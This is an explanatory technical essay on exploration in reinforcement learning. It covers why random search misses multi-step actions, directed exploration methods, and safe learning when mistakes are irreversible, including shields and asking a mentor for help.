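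ReQueST selects four kinds of runs to show for labelling: those with high predicted reward, which can expose overestimates; those with low predicted reward, which provide examples of danger; those where its predictions are uncertain; and those unlike any it has already shown. In a simple navigation task, the agent trained far from a trap and then started next to it. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state and never entered the trap, while agents trained with labels for real runs only failed 75% of the time. However, the labels came from a program standing in for a person, and the method learned about movement from random exploration.

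*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated arena with no walls, where it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to avoid falls, and the world model learned from their recordings to predict images. Two other contractors spent ten hours rating imagined clips. For each clip, they drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and fell below zero near the edge.

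The resulting agent collected two apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent collected all three, but fell more than 900 times before learning not to. ReQueST had between 3 and 20 times fewer accidents during training, all of them contractors' mistakes. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording with an accident and repeated the whole process, including the ratings, the final agent was about as safe.

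This last result comes closest to solving the lava problem without a recorded death. The world model only had to predict what approaching the edge looks like, not what happens after a fall, and people judged that approaching it was dangerous. In the lava grid, someone watching an imagined run would object when the agent stepped onto the lava, even if the model wrongly showed it walking out on the other side. But the model has to draw the lava correctly, because the viewer would not know to object if the lava disappeared from the imagined images, as the van did in Vista's video.

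The recordings also have to cover much more than an expert's usual route. Rahtz and colleagues told the contractors to explore the arena thoroughly, not just collect apples, and point out that few people could safely do the same with a helicopter. Some dangers also give no visible warning. A porcelain cup held high above a stone floor is safe until the robot opens its grip. Rahtz and colleagues suggest that recordings of dropped plastic cups might teach the model enough, if it generalises from plastic to porcelain.

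## Why random exploration misses necessary actions

An agent that gathers its own data will find many hazards by running into them. It has more trouble discovering actions that help only after several other actions have succeeded.

### The odds of opening a door by chance

Suppose an agent starts facing a key. A locked door is two squares to its left, and the goal is the square behind the door. The agent has the seven actions of MiniGrid: turn left, turn right, step forward, pick up, drop, use and "done", which changes nothing. The shortest solution takes six actions. The agent picks up the key, turns left, steps forward, uses the key on the door and steps forward twice. No other sequence of six actions reaches the goal.

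If the agent picks every action at random, a try of six actions succeeds with probability $1/7^6$, or 1 in 117,649. The probability of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{117{,}649}\right)^n,$$

which reaches 95% at about 352,000 tries, or 2.1 million actions. A single demonstration contains the same solution in six transitions, one of which shows the locked door opening.

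The estimate falls if the task is less strict. With 50 working sequences instead of one, about 7,000 tries would be enough. An agent learning a world model only needs to see the door open by chance, and it can then plan the rest if it already knows how movement works and where the goal is. Opening the door takes only the first four actions. The chance of those four actions is 1 in 2,401, so about 7,200 tries give a 95% chance of seeing it open.

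Longer tries can change the estimate much more, because the agent can make mistakes and still succeed. How much they help depends on how far a mistake sets the agent back. The table gives the average number of random actions before the first success in a simplified task where exactly one of the seven actions makes progress at each stage.

| Effect of the six wrong actions | Solution of 6 steps | Solution of 12 steps |
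|---|---|---|
| None of them does anything | 42 | 84 |
| One undoes the last step | 147 | 546 |
| Two undo the last step | 840 | 57,246 |
| All send the agent back to the start | 137,256 | 16.1 billion |

Doubling the length of the solution only doubles the search if mistakes are harmless, but multiplies it by more than 100,000 if every mistake means starting again. The key grid is nearer the top of the table because nothing sends the agent back to the start, though it can lose progress by dropping the key or wandering off.

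Many agents follow the *ε-greedy* rule, acting at random on only a small share $\varepsilon$ of steps and otherwise taking the action that looks best. With seven actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the chance of taking any particular other action is 1 in 70. If the action that looks best is wrong at all six steps, the chance of performing the solution is $1/70^6$, a million times smaller than for an agent that acts purely at random. If it is wrong at only one step, the chance is about 1 in 110. The rule is therefore good for correcting behaviour that is almost right but very poor for finding a long new sequence of actions.

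### How a world model can preserve the gap

Planning with a learned model does not help until the agent has opened the door at least once. Suppose the agent has taken 100,000 random steps and chosen "use" about 14,000 times, but never while holding the key in front of the door, and "use" has never changed anything. The rule "using the key does nothing" fits all of these data and is simpler than the true rule. A neural network trained on them will probably also predict no change for the untried case, because "use" had no effect in any similar example.

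In this model no plan reaches the goal, so using the key at the door looks no better than turning in circles. If the planner breaks ties at random, the agent has the same odds as above. If each action carries a small penalty, the best plan is to do as little as possible. The new transitions resemble the old ones, so the model fits them too, and the next round of planning starts from the same wrong prediction. This is how the online-only agent of Curtis and colleagues could fail to learn what the key does in Unlock.

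A single lucky opening may be enough to break the loop, depending on the type of model. In POMDP Coder, the opening would lower the coverage score to below 1, and the system would prompt the language model for a repair. In a neural network, the opening would be one term among 100,000 in the training loss, and the network might need several more examples before its prediction changed.

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a planner that gets stuck even though nothing in its model is false. In the "deep sea" problem, a diver starts at the top left of a square grid with $N$ rows. Every action moves the diver down one row and either left or right. A chest at the bottom right is equally likely to contain treasure, which gives a reward of 1, or a bomb, which gives a reward of $-1$. Each step right along the diagonal towards the chest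 gives a reward of $-0.01/N$. The diver also has to learn which of two buttons moves it right in each square.

A planner that uses its best estimate values the chest at zero, the average of treasure and bomb. The trip there carries a penalty and no expected benefit, so the planner avoids it and is unlikely ever to learn what the chest contains. But this information would be very valuable, because a diver who knew the chest held treasure could collect 0.99 in every later episode.

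With random actions added, the agent can eventually reach the chest, but it takes a very long time. An agent that acts purely at random reaches the chest only if it goes right $N$ times in a row, so it needs $2^N$ episodes on average. For $N = 50$, that is about 1.1 quadrillion episodes (Osband and colleagues write "over a quintillion", which is too high). An agent that goes right whenever it knows how would need at most 50, because in each episode it learns which button moves it right in at least one more square on the diagonal. Methods based on optimism or curiosity are meant to make an agent this persistent without telling it where to go.

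### Why search time can grow exponentially

The deep sea is an extreme design, but a similar problem arises if random actions are even slightly more likely to lead away from the goal than toward it. Whitehead (1991), in *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for *Q-learning*, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state from experience. If all the estimates start at zero and only the goal gives a reward, the agent has nothing to guide it and moves at random until it first reaches the goal.

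Whitehead analysed worlds where every action can be reversed and every state offers the same mix of actions that lead towards the goal, lead away from it, or leave the distance unchanged. Let $P_+$ be the probability that a random action leads away from the goal, counting only actions that change the distance, and let $P_- = 1 - P_+$. If $P_+$ is above one half, the expected search time grows exponentially with the size of the world, with base $P_+/P_-$. If the two probabilities are equal, the time grows only in proportion to the greatest distance from the goal.

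The difference is very large even for small imbalances. Suppose the agent starts 10 steps from the goal in a world whose farthest states are 100 steps away, and every action changes the distance. The same random walk then gives these averages:

| Actions that lead away from the goal | Average steps to the first success |
|---|---|
| 45% | 100 |
| 50% | 1,910 |
| 51% | 22,000 |
| 55% | 25 billion |

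Whitehead argues that many real tasks have more wrong actions than right ones. A robot that assembles an engine by trying parts at random will usually make no progress or make matters worse, because the parts must go on in a fairly strict order. This is an argument by analogy, since real tasks are less uniform than the worlds in the proof. Whitehead also notes that a learned model doesn't help during the first attempt, because the agent has not yet collected the experience needed to make it accurate.

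Watching a skilled agent removes most of the search. If the learner can see that agent's states, actions and rewards, and starts again after a failed attempt, Whitehead's bound on the expected time grows in proportion to the length of the solution, regardless of the size of the world. Watching other beginners helps much less. A hundred of them can divide the search time by roughly a hundred, but a search of 25 billion steps would still take about 250 million.

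In the "combination lock" or chain problem, the agent must choose "right" $n$ times in a row, and the only other action sends it back to the beginning instead of causing a drift away from the goal. A random agent needs $2^{n+1} - 2$ steps on average, which is about 2.1 million for a chain of 20, compared with 20 steps for an agent that knows the way.

Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, use the chain to explain the difficulty of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player moves an explorer through rooms full of traps. Deep reinforcement learning systems that did well on other Atari games with ε-greedy exploration had great difficulty with this one. When the explorer dies, the game returns it to the starting point, so one wrong move can erase progress through a long series of traps. Pong and the racing game Enduro also restart after a failure,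 but their restart points are spread more evenly over the situations that the player has to learn about, so a failure doesn't repeatedly return the player to the start of one long chain. This comparison is broad, since Liu and Brunskill did not measure the length of any chain in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### When random actions are enough

Random exploration remains popular because it is simple and often works. Liu and Brunskill looked for conditions that guarantee it will work in a reasonable time, meaning a time that grows as a power of the number of states and actions instead of exponentially. Their analysis uses $\phi(s)$, the share of time that a random agent spends in state $s$ in the long run. The bound on the time to try every action in every state contains the sum

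$$\sum_s \frac{1}{\phi(s)},$$

so a few extremely rare states can make it enormous. In the chain, the share halves with each step and is about one in a million after 20 steps. The bound also depends on bottlenecks, such as a narrow doorway between two large rooms, because a random agent takes a long time to pass through them.

$\phi(s)$ does not become exponentially small if every action that leads from one state to another has a matching action that leads back with the same probability. Most grid worlds in which an agent moves in four directions meet this condition. So does the standard Taxi problem, in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger, if the agent can undo a pickup or drop-off. Liu and Brunskill argue that Pong roughly meets it too, though only after they ignore the ball's speed and the edges of the screen.

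A small grid with one key and one door has few traps, and a random agent with enough time should eventually open the door. The online-only version of POMDP Coder had only ten episodes per seed, far too few to expect this to happen, so its failure to discover the key's effect is not evidence that the search is exponentially hard. But a search time that is reasonable in theory can still be too long in practice. In the test by Six and colleagues, DreamerV3 won no Unlock episodes after 1,000 episodes without demonstrations.

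Liu and Brunskill's condition ignores rewards, which can make the search much easier or harder. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, include them in a quantity they call the *myopic exploration gap*. Suppose the agent currently prefers policy $\pi$. For a small world that can be stored as a table, the gap is

$$\alpha = \max_{\pi',\,c}\ \frac{V^{\pi'} - V^{\pi}}{\sqrt{c}},$$

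where $\pi'$ is another policy and $c$ is at least 1. The number $c$ must be large enough that, at each step of the episode, neither $\pi$ nor $\pi'$ visits any state-action pair more than $c$ times as often as the exploring agent does. It plays the same part here as the concentrability coefficient does for recorded data. The number of episodes in which the agent still prefers a poor policy is at most proportional to $1/\alpha^2$, apart from factors for the length of the episode and the complexity of the problem. Dann and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so for the hardest problems this dependence is unavoidable.

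The formula requires only a nearby policy that is noticeably better than the agent's current one, so the agent does not have to find the best policy at once. Dann and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where the goal is 13 steps away and the agent has no time for detours. In one version, only the goal gives a reward, while in another, "breadcrumbs" along the route each give a small reward of $1/26$. If the agent has four actions, acts at random half the time and finds a breadcrumb every three steps, $1/\alpha^2$ is at most about 346,000. Without the breadcrumbs, it can be as high as 2.2 trillion.

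Small rewards in the wrong place can be harmful. In a third version, they lead to a corner far from the goal. The agent learns to collect them all and must then change almost its entire route to find the larger reward, which again takes exponentially many episodes. In the key grid, a small reward for picking up the key would help, but a reward for collecting coins at the far end of the room might keep the agent away from the door.

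### Finding diamonds in Minecraft

Finding a diamond in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools in a randomly generated world, requires a long series of actions. The player has to collect wood, make tools from it, use them to mine stone and iron, and make an iron pickaxe before mining a diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025).

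Video PreTraining, or VPT, a 2022 project by Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, tested how much human examples help with this search. The researchers first trained a network to imitate people in online videos of the game, then improved it with reinforcement learning until it could obtain diamonds. When they started reinforcement learning from a random network instead, the agent earned almost no reward and did not learn to collect wood reliably, which is normally the first step.

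Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) reported in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* that DreamerV3 had found diamonds without human data, which earlier evidence had strongly suggested were necessary. In their 2023 preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, every DreamerV3 agent trained on the game found a diamond within 100 million steps. At 36,000 steps per half hour, that is about 58 days of continuous play, and some 4,200 times as many actions as an experienced player needs to get one diamond. Training took nine days on one graphics processor, while VPT's imitation stage alone took about nine days on 720.

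DreamerV3 explores by adding a small bonus for keeping its choice of actions random, rather than by seeking out uncertain outcomes. The bonus has more influence while rewards are small or absent, so the agent behaves fairly randomly until it finds a reward and then becomes more focused. This undirected exploration succeeded in a task with a very long solution.

The rewards help to explain why, because the agent earns them for progress through a sequence of 12 items and doesn't have to find a diamond before it learns anything. These rewards work like the breadcrumbs in the grid. Once the agent can collect wood reliably, it only has to discover the next item by chance, not the whole sequence. Its world model also helps it use each discovery, since it can practise the successful behaviour in imagined runs. Several strong algorithms that Hafner and colleagues compared with DreamerV3 got as far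 as the iron pickaxe with these rewards, but none found a diamond.

Breaking a block normally requires holding down a button for some time, which is hard for an agent that chooses a new action at every step. An agent that presses the button with probability 0.9 at each step will hold it for 50 steps in a row only about 0.5% of the time. Hafner and colleagues followed earlier work in using a setting that makes blocks easier to break. Their agents also used a simpler set of actions than VPT, which controlled the mouse and keyboard directly and had to make tools through the game's menus. Because the tasks differed in these ways, comparing the two results does not isolate how much human videos help.

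Finding a diamond at some point in training is also a weaker achievement than finding one in most games. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) describes DreamerV3 as solving the diamond task only occasionally. Still, DreamerV3 shows that demonstrations are not necessary when an agent can play for weeks, die without consequence and receive rewards along the way. A physical robot rarely has any of these advantages. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap give similar reasons for training DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, only on a fixed set of recorded data, from which it learned to obtain diamonds.

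### Sampling for an emergency stop

A capable trained policy can also fail to try a necessary action. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues found this in November 2026, in *ReactBench-AD*, when they tested whether reinforcement learning could teach a driving system to brake for an obstacle. The system, ReCogDrive, had already learned to drive by imitating recorded human driving, which contains few emergency stops. The test therefore concerns further training of a policy, not a random agent learning a world model.

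The researchers edited 300 real driving scenes so that a pedestrian or a stationary car blocked the vehicle's path, with a collision 1.5 or 2 seconds away. They then applied the sampling step of GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used to train ReCogDrive. For each scene, GRPO samples a group of trajectories, scores them and makes those with above-average scores more likely. If every trajectory gets the same score, the system learns nothing from that scene.

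With 32 trajectories per scene, only 26.3% of the groups gave any learning signal, and only 1.3% would have reinforced a safe trajectory. The results depended strongly on the obstacle:

| Obstacle (100 scenes each) | Groups with any learning signal | Groups that would reinforce a safe trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing pedestrian | 53 | 3 |
| Standing pedestrian | 26 | 1 |
| Stationary car | 0 | 0 |

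With the 8 trajectories per scene that ReCogDrive normally uses in training, 12.7% of the groups gave a signal and 0.3% would have reinforced a safe trajectory. Quadrupling the number of samples therefore helped, but not nearly enough. For stationary cars, even 3,200 sampled trajectories produced no group with a difference in score. The samples stayed too close to what the system already did, much as an ε-greedy agent rarely gets far from its greedy route.

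Most of the groups that did give a signal would have reinforced the wrong behavior. The scoring system simulates how the car would follow each planned trajectory, and the simulated car sometimes missed the pedestrian or only grazed them from the side. A plan that went through the pedestrian could therefore get a high score.

Theodoridis and colleagues measured only the first round of sampling and did not train the system this way. Rare signals might have built up over a longer run, and braking learned for pedestrians might have carried over to cars. The researchers concluded that such training was unlikely to work and supplied demonstrations of the missing behaviour instead. For each training scene with an obstacle in the way, they kept the path the car had driven and calculated how it should slow down to stop one metre before the obstacle, with braking limited to 8 metres per second squared.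 They mixed these demonstrations with ordinary driving and with scenes where the object was harmlessly beside the path, so that the system would not learn to brake for every inserted object.

Before this training, seeing the obstacle raised the share of safe plans by 0.5 percentage points, compared with the system's plans for the same scenes without the obstacle. After only 276 training updates, the increase was 41.4 points, while the score for ordinary driving fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. The researchers also tested the system on unedited images of nearly stationary vehicles ahead, changing only the reported speed so that a collision was imminent. The share of safe plans in these scenes rose from 6.8% before training to 54.2% after it, so the system still failed in almost half of them.

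## Directed exploration and the cost of fatal mistakes

The exponential search times in the previous section come from choosing actions at random. An agent that tracks which actions it has not tried, and plans to try them, can learn the same worlds much faster without any demonstrations. But some of those actions are fatal, and the agent will try them too.

### Assuming the best about untried actions

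Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) described R-MAX, a simple algorithm of this kind. In its initial world model, every action in every state earns the largest possible reward. The agent works out the best policy under this model, follows it, and counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Once it has tried a state-action pair a set number of times, $m$, it replaces the optimistic assumption for that pair with the rewards and transitions it observed, then plans again. It needs no random actions, because planning with the optimistic rewards leads it to state-action pairs it has not tried enough.

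In the 20-step chain from the previous section, where every wrong move sends the agent back to the beginning, a random agent needs about 2.1 million steps on average to reach the end. R-MAX needs at most 230 if trying each state-action pair once is enough, as it is in a deterministic world. It makes the wrong move at most once from each of the 20 positions, which takes up to $1 + 2 + \dots + 20 = 210$ steps including the walks to those positions, and the final run takes 20 more.

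Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that R-MAX reaches nearly the best possible average reward in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The main idea is that an optimistic model may overestimate a policy's reward but rarely underestimates it. If the policy that looks best keeps the agent among state-action pairs it has tried often, the model is accurate there, so the policy is close to optimal. Otherwise, the agent has a fair chance of reaching a pair it has not tried enough, which adds one to that pair's count. This can happen at most $m|S||A|$ times, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions.

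The same optimism would lead an agent to try a key on a locked door, because the model predicts a reward for doing so until the agent has tried it. But a bound that is polynomial in the number of states can still be far too large. A room with 20 switches has about a million states, even without counting the agent's position, and R-MAX learns about each one separately. An agent that sees the world through a camera may never encounter exactly the same state twice.

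### Rewarding disagreement between models

For worlds like these, the agent needs a measure of novelty that carries over between similar states. Plan2Explore, which Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues introduced in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), uses disagreement. It trains $K$ networks to predict features of the next image, each from different random starting parameters, and rewards the agent for actions on which their predictions $\mu_k$ differ:

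$$r_{\text{explore}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\lVert \mu_k(s,a) - \bar\mu(s,a) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average prediction. The agent trains on imagined runs to collect as much of this reward as it can, so it can head for a place that it expects to be informative before it has been there. Several of the offline methods described earlier use a similar quantity as a warning to keep away. Plan2Explore uses it as a reason to go.

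Rewarding disagreement between networks works better than rewarding prediction error when outcomes are random. Suppose a lamp comes on half the time, whatever the agent does. An agent rewarded for prediction error could watch the lamp forever, because even the best possible prediction has a squared error of 0.25. In Plan2Explore, the networks all learn to predict 0.5, so they stop disagreeing and the reward fades. It may fade slowly if the random scene is complicated, such as leaves moving in the wind.

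The measure also has the weakness it had in the offline setting. If every network has learned that "use" changes nothing, their predictions for using the key at the door will probably match, and the agent gets no reward for trying it. In a large world, the networks' predictions can also differ about a great many things, most of them unrelated to the task.

### Random and exploratory data for a video model

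In *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments*, Savov, Kazemi and colleagues measured how much directed exploration improves a world model that generates video. They first trained the model on random play in 200 platform games, then trained it further on 50 of these games with matching controls. The model learned to respond to basic commands such as moving and jumping. But a random player seldom gets far into a game, so the training data included little of the later parts.

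The researchers then trained an exploring agent whose only reward was the model's uncertainty. The model predicts each patch of the next image by choosing from a fixed set of codes, and the reward is high when the model spreads its probability over many codes. Most of the image is static background, so the reward counts only the most uncertain quarter of the patches. The agent learned to move forward and get past obstacles because that brought new scenery into view.

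For three games, Savov and colleagues trained the model further on 10,000 sessions of either random or exploratory play. They tested both versions on recordings of skilled agents. PSNR measures, in decibels, how closely the predicted images match the real ones. Control is the drop in PSNR when the model receives a random action in place of the real one, so a higher number means its predictions depend more on the action.

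| Game | PSNR, random data | PSNR, exploratory data | Control, random data | Control, exploratory data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Island II | 27.8 | 33.6 | 1.24 | 2.09 |
| Super Mario Bros | 34.9 | 37.8 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Smurfs | 22.2 | 29.5 | 0.69 | 2.06 |

The PSNR gains correspond to a squared error roughly two to five times lower. Extra random play barely helped, improving PSNR by less than one decibel in every game in a faster test that predicted all the frames at once.

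The exploratory version's image quality may have improved partly because it had been trained on later scenes. The control scores are closer to what a planner needs, and they improved in all three games, though only slightly in Super Mario Bros. None of the measures shows whether the model learned a particular necessary action. The uncertainty reward also distinguishes what the model has not yet learned from what is random less well than disagreement between models does, because a single model's uncertainty about a truly random event remains however often the event appears in training.

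### Discovering the rules of unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test of discovery, made up of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The agent sees a grid of coloured pixels and has a set of actions, and it must find out what the actions do, what the objects are and what counts as winning. Later levels add new rules. To score a level, the human action count is divided by the agent's and the result is squared, so an agent that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. There is a small bonus for beating the human. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*.

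*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 1.5% to 78.4% on the 25 public games. The language model writes a world model as a Python program and repairs it whenever a prediction fails, much as POMDP Coder does. It also keeps notes on ideas that are too vague to program. When the program contains a route to a reward, the agent follows it and either wins or finds an error in the program. Otherwise, the agent runs an experiment.

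To choose experiments, OPINE-World counts what happened each time an action affected a type of object in a given context. It gives each combination a priority of

$$1 - \frac{\text{count of the most common outcome}}{1 + \text{number of observations}}.$$

After one observation the priority is 0.5, and after nine identical ones it is 0.1. If ten tries split evenly between two outcomes, it is about 0.55. The games contain no randomness, so a split means the description of the context leaves out something important, such as the object's colour. The system then looks for a property that would explain the split.

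Courtis and colleagues removed this record of uncertainty and ran the system again. They also tried replacing 10% of the agent's new plans with blind exploration of a random object, but stopped that comparison after 400 actions per game to save money.

| Version | Score, full budget | Games completed, full budget | Score, 400 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.4% | 20 of 25 | 66.0% |
| Without the uncertainty record | 58.2% | 12 of 25 | 53.0% |
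| Without the record, with random exploration | not run | not run | 39.5% |

Random exploration made the weakened system worse, probably because it interrupted plans that were already working. The agent without the record could still reason about what to try, and often reasoned well. In fifteen games, the full-budget version without the record scored higher than the full-budget version with it, or within five points of it.

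The researchers also read the agents' actions and notes to find out why the weakened system failed. In seven games, it kept repeating similar actions or attending to familiar objects while others remained untested. In three more, it overlooked or misread a rule it needed. In the game cn04, for example, the agent arranged the pieces so that seven "feet" lined up exactly, and got no reward. It tried variations, wrote at step 928 that the approach was wrong, and by step 972 had built the same arrangement again. It had never properly worked out what a button did. It scored 47.6% on this game, compared with 100% for the full system.

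These habits did not always hurt performance. In two of the seven games with repetitive behaviour, the weakened system still scored 100%. Seven other games showed no meaningful difference in which rules the two versions tested, and in one the full system used actions on an uncertainty unrelated to the goal. Still, the worst failures look much like the problem with the key. An agent can keep rearranging what it already understands without finding the one interaction it has left out.

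Results on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the software around the model and have changed quickly. Courtis and colleagues report the first four scores in the next table, as of July 2026. The November scores come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Test setup | Score |
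|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Model alone | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Model alone | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OPINE-World | 78.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | NOOA, agent software from NVIDIA | 85.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard setup, November | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard setup, November | 79% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models, November | 100% |

The November tests may have used different games, so small differences between the two groups mean little. But pretrained models can now discover most of the necessary actions in these games without seeing anyone play them. They have a great deal of general knowledge, which the random agents in the previous section lacked. They can also use a lot of computation. OPINE-World used up to two billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) on a single game. And they can recover from mistakes, because an agent that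 ruins a level can restart it.

### When the agent cannot restart

The grid from the earlier sections has five ways to step from the floor into the lava, and R-MAX's optimistic model also assigns each of these the maximum reward until the agent has tried it $m$ times. If $m$ is 10, the agent could die 50 times before its model is correct, though a model that generalised from one lava square to the next would need fewer deaths. In a simulator this takes only 50 short episodes, but a robot with only one body can't continue learning after the first death.

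Guarantees like R-MAX's therefore depend on *ergodicity*, the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) consider this assumption unrealistic for most physical systems. For example, a helicopter cannot fly back to where it started after it has crashed.

Without that assumption, no learning rule can be safe and successful in every world. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing indicates which is which, so an agent that can learn only by trying has to guess.

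### Why trying everything ends badly

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result about agents that cannot start over. They consider every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including ones that change over time. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in any of these environments, it eventually does as well as any policy could from its current position. This standard is lenient, because even an agent stuck at the bottom of a pit meets it if no other policy would do better from there.

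Their main assumption, which they call No Heaven, is that the real environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever. They then show that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying everything. Suppose the agent has many chances to press a red button, but presses it three times and never again. A second environment could be identical to the real one until the fourth press, after which every reward is the maximum forever. The agent's experience would be the same in both, but in the second it would fall permanently short of the best policy, which is to press once more. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every environment must therefore press the button a fourth time. The same argument applies to every later press.

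The proof covers any sequence of actions a program could carry out, including dangerous ones. If some sequence has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 500 tries is at most $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, and the chance of surviving endless tries is zero. The agent can avoid destruction only if it stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated" because they think a capable agent in the real world will nearly always have the means to destroy itself. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the means. They also prove a slightly weaker version of the result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

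The result concerns an unlimited future and doesn't estimate how long an agent will last. It also applies only to agents that meet this standard of optimality, and an agent can survive by giving it up. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always earns 0.5, while another earns nothing unless the environment has changed, in which case it earns 1 from then on. After a failed test at step 100, the agent puts the probability that the change will ever come at 1 in 103. With a discount factor of 0.9, testing again is worth at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for playing safe, so the agent stops testing. It may therefore miss much higher rewards.

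### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel let the agent explore only where it can probably get back home. The agent has a belief $\beta$, which assigns a probability to each way the world might work. An exploration policy is *δ-safe* if, whenever someone calls the agent back, there is a return policy that gets it home with probability at least $\delta$, averaged over $\beta$. Within this limit, the agent can seek an exploration bonus like the one in R-MAX.

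The return policy has to be the same for every world the agent thinks possible. Suppose a robot can cross to an island and knows that only one of the two bridges back will hold, but not which one. There is a safe way back in either case, but neither bridge is safe in both. Averaging the possible worlds into one model is also unsafe. If a door behind the robot is equally likely to be working or permanently jammed, the average model contains a door that opens half the time, so the robot would expect to get through after a few tries.

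Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that subtracts an extra amount for each uncertain step. A computer can check this condition efficiently, and any policy that meets it is δ-safe, but the agent may leave some safe places unexplored.

The method still permits a failure to return with probability up to $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.99$, that is 1 chance in 100. A robot that took this risk on each of 100 separate outings would have only about a 37% chance of returning from all of them. The calculation also depends on the agent's belief, so an agent that is certain lava is floor will consider crossing it perfectly safe. Moldovan and Abbeel stress that the agent must be able to learn about places before visiting them, for example by judging a slope from a distance.

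### Remembering fatal actions

A *shield* is a filter that blocks certain actions before the agent can take them. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) start with an empty shield. When an action turns out to be catastrophic in some state, the system adds that state-action pair to the shield's table, and no agent with access to the table can then take that action in that state.

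Each fatal pair can therefore cause at most one accident per table. Ten agents with separate tables could have the same accident ten times, but agents sharing a table would have it at most once. The method therefore suits a fleet of cars much better than a single irreplaceable robot. It also needs a limited number of distinct states, a table small enough to store, and a way to identify the action that caused the disaster. That action may come well before the crash, since a collision can become unavoidable several seconds before impact.

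Shperberg and colleagues tested the shield in a grid where the lava's location varied between episodes. They prevented the agents from generalising from one lava square to another. Only the shielded agent reliably learned the best policy. The same learning algorithm without a shield usually learned to stand still, apparently because it learned from repeated penalties of 1,000 that moving was dangerous. Two risk-averse agents had even fewer accidents than the shielded one, but they hardly moved either. Ten shielded agents with a shared table learned about ten times faster than ten with separate tables.

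Even one accident per fatal pair can add up to a great many, because the table cannot block a pair until it has been tried, and the test grid had about $2 \times 10^{25}$ possible arrangements of lava. A neural network could learn to block similar actions in advance, but it might also block safe ones or allow a fatal action that had already been tried.

### Asking for help

An agent can also learn that an action is dangerous from someone who already knows. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from what the mentor does. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. But Plaut and colleagues (2025) point out that guarantees of this type measure an agent's performance from whatever state it has reached, so they don't limit the damage it does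 in getting there.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do limit it. In each round their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. The payoff is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, so the product of all the payoffs is the probability of surviving to the end. The agent never sees these probabilities. To learn from the mentor's answers, it relies on an assumption called *local generalisation*, under which advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the payoff for action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

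$$\big|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for some constant $L$.

This assumption isn't enough if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose that situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and that the right action in each section is unrelated to the right action in any other. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the right action in at most 1,000 sections and must guess in the rest. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times. With $L = 1$, each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving them all, while the mentor would certainly have survived. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls towards zero is almost sure to cause a catastrophe eventually.

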